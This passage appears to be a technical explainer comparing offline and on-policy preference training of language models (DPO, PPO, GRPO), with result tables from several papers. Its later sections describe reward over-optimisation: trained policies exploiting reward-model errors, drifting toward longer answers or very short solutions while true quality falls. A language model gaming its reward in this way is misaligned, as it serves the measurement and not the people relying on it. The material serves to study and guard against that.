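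Within a single step, the trainer treats both answers as given, so the step is ordinary supervised learning on a very small dataset. The difference appears between steps, when the updated model generates the answers for the next dataset. This makes a falling loss harder to interpret, since each value comes from different pairs. If the trainer replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model, every log-ratio returns to zero and the loss goes back to 0.693, however much the model has improved.

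### PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also train on new answers, but they maximise the expected reward directly instead of predicting which of two answers wins. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward. If two of eight solutions to a mathematics problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct solutions have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Each answer then gets an SFT step multiplied by its advantage, which reverses the step for wrong solutions. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. DPO can't form a pair from such a group either.

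PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward of an unfinished answer, and uses this estimate where GRPO uses the group average. PPO can also take several steps on the same answers. To keep those steps small, it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the answer was written. With a limit of 20%, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%.

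GRPO's loss has a useful gradient, but its value doesn't measure fit. If the eight solutions are equally long, the loss is exactly zero before the first step on them (leaving out the KL term), whether two or six of them are correct.

### One starting model and several schedules

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO. A year later, Shusheng Xu and others reported the opposite in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, and a team led by Yunhao Tang also found that offline methods performed worse than online ones. Xu's comparison changed both the algorithm and the source of the answers, so it could not separate their effects.

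Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss and varied the refresh interval, always starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known solution, and the trainer paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. The table shows accuracy on three sets of test problems, averaged over 50 attempts:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
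|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| On-policy DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the on-policy gain on Math500. The last four rows differ little relative to the reported standard errors, which are 1.1 to 1.3 points on Math500 and about 5 on AMC23. Training on answers from a model up to a hundred steps old apparently worked as well as training on new ones.

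For instruction following, the prompts were 1,000 real requests to ChatGPT, and a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, chose the best and worst answers. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
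| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | 78.7% | 58.5% | 60.7% | 49.8% |
| On-policy DPO | 83.1% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

(The paper swaps the headings of the two middle columns, as the form of the error margins and a second table in the paper show.) Here the advantage of newer answers is much larger, although the two judges rank GRPO and on-policy DPO differently on Arena-Hard. With 32 prompts per step and up to 1,500 steps, training used each prompt up to 48 times, and an updated generator could produce new answers each time.

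The second experiment, on instruction following, is also a cleaner comparison because the reference model stayed fixed throughout. In the mathematics runs, the semi-online and on-policy versions refreshed both the generator and the reference model, while the offline version kept the original reference, so the versions differed in two ways.

The refreshed reference may explain why on-policy DPO and GRPO did equally well at mathematics. If the trainer refreshes the reference before every step, the DPO weight is always one half, so each step is half an SFT step on the correct solution minus half an SFT step on the incorrect one, multiplied by $\beta$. GRPO with a group of two, one correct and one incorrect, has advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 and takes the same step without the factor of $\beta$. Both methods therefore raise and lower the probability of much the same answers, although they differ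 in how many answers they use per prompt, in their settings and in GRPO's KL term.

This is also the step that unlikelihood training takes, and on fixed pairs its push never weakens. When the model generates new answers, it rarely samples a solution that has become very improbable, so the push on that solution stops by itself. Lanchantin and colleagues report that the preferred answers' log-probabilities did not fall substantially in their mathematics runs, and that adding an SFT loss did not help.

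### Coverage of good answers

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect newer answers to help. An answer's score depends on a list of features, and comparing two answers is informative only if they differ in those features. Coverage, $C$, compares how much answers vary under the model that writes them with how much they vary under the best policy. If $C=1$, the model's answers vary at least as much as the best policy's. If $C=100$, they vary a hundred times less in some direction, and learning about that direction takes correspondingly more pairs.

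Offline training pays for poor coverage throughout. Let $R$ bound how far the starting model's parameters can lie from the best policy's, let $C$ be the worst coverage at that distance, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error one is willing to accept. Apart from constants and minor logarithmic factors, Kim and colleagues show that the required numbers of pairs are

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

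The offline bound applies to every method that learns only from the starting model's answers, so a better loss function could not avoid it. In the worst case, $C$ grows exponentially with $R$. For $R=10$, $C=e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give about 2.2 million pairs offline and 100,000 on-policy. Both methods need about $C$ pairs before they learn anything useful. But the on-policy learner then moves closer to the best policy, where coverage is better, so its next batch is more informative and takes it closer still.

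*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* analyses a simplified version of DPO in which a single training step raises an answer's score if the answer wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model predicts. The step does not directly change the score of an answer that never appears in the data, however good that answer is.

The theorem assumes a simple class of policies, preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a source that labels new answers with people's true preferences. The paper supports fixed data more than its title suggests. Kim and colleagues describe a fixed distribution of prompts and answers, calculated before training to make the features vary as much as possible. If half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough and the dependence on $C$ disappears. Nobody knows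 the right features for real texts, so generating new answers is the practical substitute.

### New answers with no new human judgements

When a program checks solutions, it gives each new solution a correct new label. Labels from a reward model trained on the old human choices, however, can't contain any information about people that wasn't already in the old pairs. This follows from the data processing inequality in information theory. On-policy training can still give better results than training on the old pairs.

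In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with DPO on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. For on-policy training, the language model generated 25 new summaries for each prompt, and they ran DPO on pairs made from the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. The loss and all the settings were the same as in offline training. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from on-policy training, even when both models had trained for the same number of steps. A round of on-policy training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO.

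This contradicts a theorem in the same paper. If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scores, and every stage of training reaches its optimum, offline and on-policy training end with the same policy. One of the assumptions must fail in practice, and Swamy and colleagues test several suggestions:

- Xu and others had argued that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem. But both versions here use the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the number of prompts for on-policy training barely raised the win rate.
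- On-policy methods may stay closer to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but the form of regularisation was the same in both versions.
- Reward models may be better at using varied data. Even when all the comparisons involved summaries from a single model, a further on-policy round still improved the policy trained offline.

Tang's team had ruled out other explanations and concluded that on-policy answers are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain how they help, since the labels are only the reward model's estimates.

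They found that the reward model predicted held-out choices better than scores computed from a policy's log-probabilities, when both models were built on the same network and trained on the same choices. The reward model was also better at selecting the best of several new summaries.

They explain this by a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A path through a maze can be judged by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy that produces the path has to choose the right direction at every junction. If training finds simple functions more readily than complicated ones, it can learn a function that judges answers, here called a judge, with relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then uses the judge to train a policy, which limits the search to policies that are best for some simple judge.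 Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the same comparisons but are not best for any simple judge.

Comparing reward models of different sizes gives the argument some support. A reward model much smaller than the language model selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better. So judging summaries does not seem to require a large network, but this doesn't show how much harder it is to write them. The argument also depends on neural networks tending to learn simple functions first, and theorists have several competing explanations for why they do.

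### Passing on the judge's probabilities

If a better judge is the main advantage, it should be possible to use one without generating new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, try this. They train an ordinary reward model on the fixed pairs, calculate the probability $\hat p$ that it gives to each recorded choice, and run DPO with the target

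$$t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p.$$

This is label smoothing with a different amount for each pair. With $\alpha=0.5$, a choice that the reward model rates as very likely, with $\hat p=0.98$, has a target of 0.99 and a best margin of 4.6. A choice that it rates as unlikely, with $\hat p=0.3$, has a target of 0.65 and a best margin of 0.62.

In the controlled experiment, a larger reward model played the part of the public. It relabelled dialogue data for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and judged the results. The win rates below average comparisons with the SFT model's answers and with the preferred answers in the data:

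| Training | Win rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| Offline DPO with the reward model's probabilities | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| DPO on new answers, after round 1 | 41.2% | – |
| After round 2 | 61.8% | – |
| After round 3 | 72.7% | 2.67 |

The paper calls the distilled version comparable to three rounds of training on new answers, but it closes only half of the gap. The separate reward model was also in use from the first round, when the model training on new answers was still far behind offline DPO. Each round typically uses only a third of the prompts, which explains part of the slow start. Even so, the advantage seems to come partly from the separate reward model and partly from the repeated generation.

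Zhang and colleagues also randomly flipped preference labels and found that DPO's policy could memorise them, while a reward model built on the same network could not. They take this as a sign that reward models are a simpler class of function. The inability to memorise can't be a general property of reward models, since InstructGPT's reward model overfitted within a single pass when its pairs were shuffled.

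### When other models' answers work better

Lanchantin and colleagues' offline answers came from the starting model. Most public preference data contain answers from other models, some of them much stronger, and in that case newer answers don't always win. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models for two rounds each. In every round the pairs came either from UltraFeedback, whose answers a pool of models including GPT-4 had written, or from the model in training. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

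| First round, second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, fixed | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| Own, own | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama, which had already been trained extensively on instructions, gained more from its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr did best when trained first on other models' answers and then on its own. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, became slightly worse after a first round on its own answers, although its win rates are so low that differences of a point or two mean little.

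Sun and colleagues suggest that training has two stages, in which a model first needs varied answers to learn general preferences and later needs high-quality answers to refine what it already does. Coverage is a simpler explanation. If a model hardly ever writes a good answer, comparing its own answers can't teach it what a good one looks like, but stronger models can supply examples. Once its own answers are reasonably good, comparing them trains it on the choices it actually has to make. The Olmo 3 recipe follows a similar order, with DPO on fixed pairs from other models before reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

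### When the score rises and quality falls

On-policy training has a weakness of its own, because it searches for answers that the judge likes, including answers that the judge likes by mistake. Take the chlorophyll answer with a score of 1.2 and the gardening answer with 0.4, and add a third answer that the reference model writes once in a thousand attempts. Its true score is −3, but the reward model, which never saw anything like it, gives it +3. If the reference model splits the rest almost equally between the first two answers, the best policies under the KL-penalised objective are these:

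| $\beta$ | Probability of the third answer | Average learnt score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 2.49 | −1.83 |

As the penalty weakens, the learnt score keeps rising, while the true score rises at first and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The reward model's average error on the reference model's answers is tiny because the reference model so rarely gives the third answer. A held-out test set would probably not contain that answer.

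Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2020. People preferred summaries from policies trained moderately against the reward model, but with further training, the predicted preference kept rising while people liked the summaries less. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect systematically in 2023, using a large reward model in place of people so that they could measure the "true" score at every point.

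A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on ordinary chat requests, with answers scored by the reward model, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Its answers also grew longer, because the reward model favoured longer ones. Training on both chat requests and checked mathematics problems gave 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.3% on Math500.

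An inaccurate reward model does more damage when training uses it over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues reran their controlled experiment with 45% of the labels flipped, which left the reward model little to learn from. Offline DPO won 37.6% of its comparisons, while the model trained on new answers won 19.3% after the first round, 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third.

DPO on fixed pairs has no separate reward model to exploit, but its loss can still improve while the answers get worse, a counterpart to over-optimisation. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained several models on UltraFeedback and measured each one's win rate against its starting model after every pass. The win rate rose for the first few passes and then dropped considerably. Stopping at the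 lowest validation loss did not give the best version, because validation loss, like training loss, is computed only on existing answers.

### Safeguards proposed in 2026

Barla and colleagues' remedy, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), trusts an answer only if several models agree on it. They split the preference data into parts and train a separate DPO-like policy on each part, with a small change to the loss that makes its estimates more cautious. The combined policy gives each answer the lowest probability that any member gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. (The full formula also adjusts the members to a common scale.) For two members and three answers, it works like this:

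| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Second member | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Lower of the two | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Combined policy | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Averaging the members would have given C a probability of 0.175. If C's 0.30 comes from a quirk in one part of the data, taking the minimum removes most of it. Adding up the minimum over all possible texts is infeasible, but sampling avoids the need to. The first member writes an answer, and the program keeps it with a probability equal to the lower value divided by the first member's own, which is 1 for A and B and one sixth for C. Otherwise the first member writes another answer. This takes 1.33 attempts on average here, and would take more if the members disagreed more.

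PEPO's guarantee requires only that the data cover the good policy it is compared with. Ordinary DPO can fall short of that policy unless the data also cover every other policy that training might produce, including terrible ones. Earlier methods with guarantees like PEPO's needed the probability of each answer in the data under the model that wrote it, which is impossible to get for answers from proprietary models.

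On AlpacaEval 2, a faster version of PEPO that takes the minimum token by token won 76.1% of comparisons against the starting Llama model and 87.2% against the starting Mistral model, each at its best point in training. The better of two earlier safeguards won 70.7% and 82.8%. With enough members, the win rate rose and then stayed level instead of falling.

These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain them. It covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and even for one prompt with three answers and 95% confidence, it requires 19 members. The experiments reached stable win rates with two or three members. With the 7-billion-parameter models, adding more made the results worse because each member had less data. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure instead of a single network, so developers can't train the result further.

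Kim and colleagues warn against a different cause of drift in on-policy training. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, the KL penalty restarts from zero each time and the changes multiply. With $\beta=1$ and a score difference of 0.8, one round multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 2.2. Three rounds multiply them by 11, as if $\beta$ had been one third from the start, and with enough rounds the policy writes only the highest-scoring answer. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the original reference model, or subtracting from each reward what the policy has already learned.

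Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. When they kept the reference model fixed and increased the training speed, the model's solutions were more likely to become extremely short, and its accuracy fell. Short solutions were more often correct at the start, so the model could easily earn early rewards by writing them. In theory, a fixed reference model limits how far the odds can move, but it did not keep this training stable.
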